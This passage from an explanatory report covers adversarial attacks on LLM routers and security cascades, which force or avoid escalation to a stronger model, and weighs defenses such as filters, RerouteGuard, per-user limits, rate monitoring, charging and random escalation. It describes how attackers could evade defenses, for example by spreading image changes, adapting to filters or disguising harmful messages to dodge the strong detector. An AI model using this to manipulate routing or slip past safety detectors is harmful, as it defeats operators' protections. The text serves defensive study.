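Liu and colleagues tried three simple ways to remove the effect of their border: compressing the image, adding noise and reducing the number of colours. Compression helped most but didn't restore normal routing, while reducing the colours had little effect. Cropping the edges would remove the border, but an attacker could probably get around this by spreading the changes over the whole image. That version of the attack also raised the cascade's accuracy, from 74% to 86% in one test.

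Sun and colleagues tested three filters that remove suspicious text from a request. The table shows the results for each filter at its strictest setting, against the version of the attack that favours escalation.

| What the filter looks for | Attacks countered | Ordinary requests wrongly treated as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | 62.0% | 24.8% |
| Unusual text patterns | 24.5% | 6.5% |
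| Few characters per token | 78.5% | 45.5% |

None of these defenses is attractive for an operator with mostly honest users, and the attack had not been adapted to evade them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report much better results for RerouteGuard, a detector that compares each query with known normal ones before the query reaches the router. It caught all the existing attacks they tried and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average. Shafran and colleagues' perplexity filter also performed well until they adapted the attack to evade it, so these figures are weak evidence of how RerouteGuard would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

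If a question-answering service flags a request as an attempt to cause escalation, it can send the request to the weaker model, so the user gains nothing from the attempt. In a security cascade, the same response would let an attacker avoid the strong detector by making a harmful message look like such an attempt.

**Limits for each user.** Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often and giving them a stricter threshold. But some of these users just ask hard questions, and the system has no history for new ones. An attacker can also open many accounts. With a limit of ten escalations per account, 5,000 extra escalations require 500 accounts, so the protection depends on how expensive accounts are to create. It should work better against a paying customer than against a saboteur using a free service.

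**Watching the escalation rate.** Sun and colleagues recommend monitoring for abnormal escalation. If requests were independent, the normal count of 5,100 escalations would typically vary by only about 70, so a jump to 50,000 would be obvious. Real traffic varies more, but an underconfidence attack is still easier to notice than the overconfidence attack in the same example, which changed the count by only 150. Monitoring doesn't identify the requests responsible, so the operator still needs a rule for handling the overflow.

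If a system keeps updating its uncertainty threshold from recent traffic, attack traffic can also shift that threshold. For example, if the system always escalates the most uncertain 5% of requests, a flood of very uncertain requests displaces the genuine doubtful cases. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) raises a similar concern about routers retrained on their own past decisions, since an attacker who sends many queries may be able to bias the next version.

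If users pay the full price of the strong model whenever it answers, forcing an escalation no longer saves them money. Charging doesn't deter a saboteur who uses stolen accounts or alters other people's requests, because the victims pay. It also suits a security filter poorly, since about 97% of the escalated requests in the example are benign and the charge would fall mostly on people whose language or subject confuses the first detector.

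**Escalating a fixed share at random.** If an operator ignores uncertainty and escalates a random 5.1% of requests, the bill is predictable and attackers can't raise it by altering inputs. But only about 8 of the 150 uncertain attacks would reach the strong detector. A small random share works better as an addition to uncertainty-based escalation. If the operator reserves 1,000 of the 6,000 places for randomly chosen requests, a flood of uncertain requests can't fill all of those 1,000 places. The operator can also use the random sample to audit confident verdicts.

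Random selection can also be fairer when a few accounts cause the flood. If the system picks an account at random and then picks one of its waiting requests, an account with 10,000 requests is no more likely to be chosen at each draw than an account with one. Most of the capacity then goes to ordinary users, unless the attacker has spread the flood over thousands of accounts.
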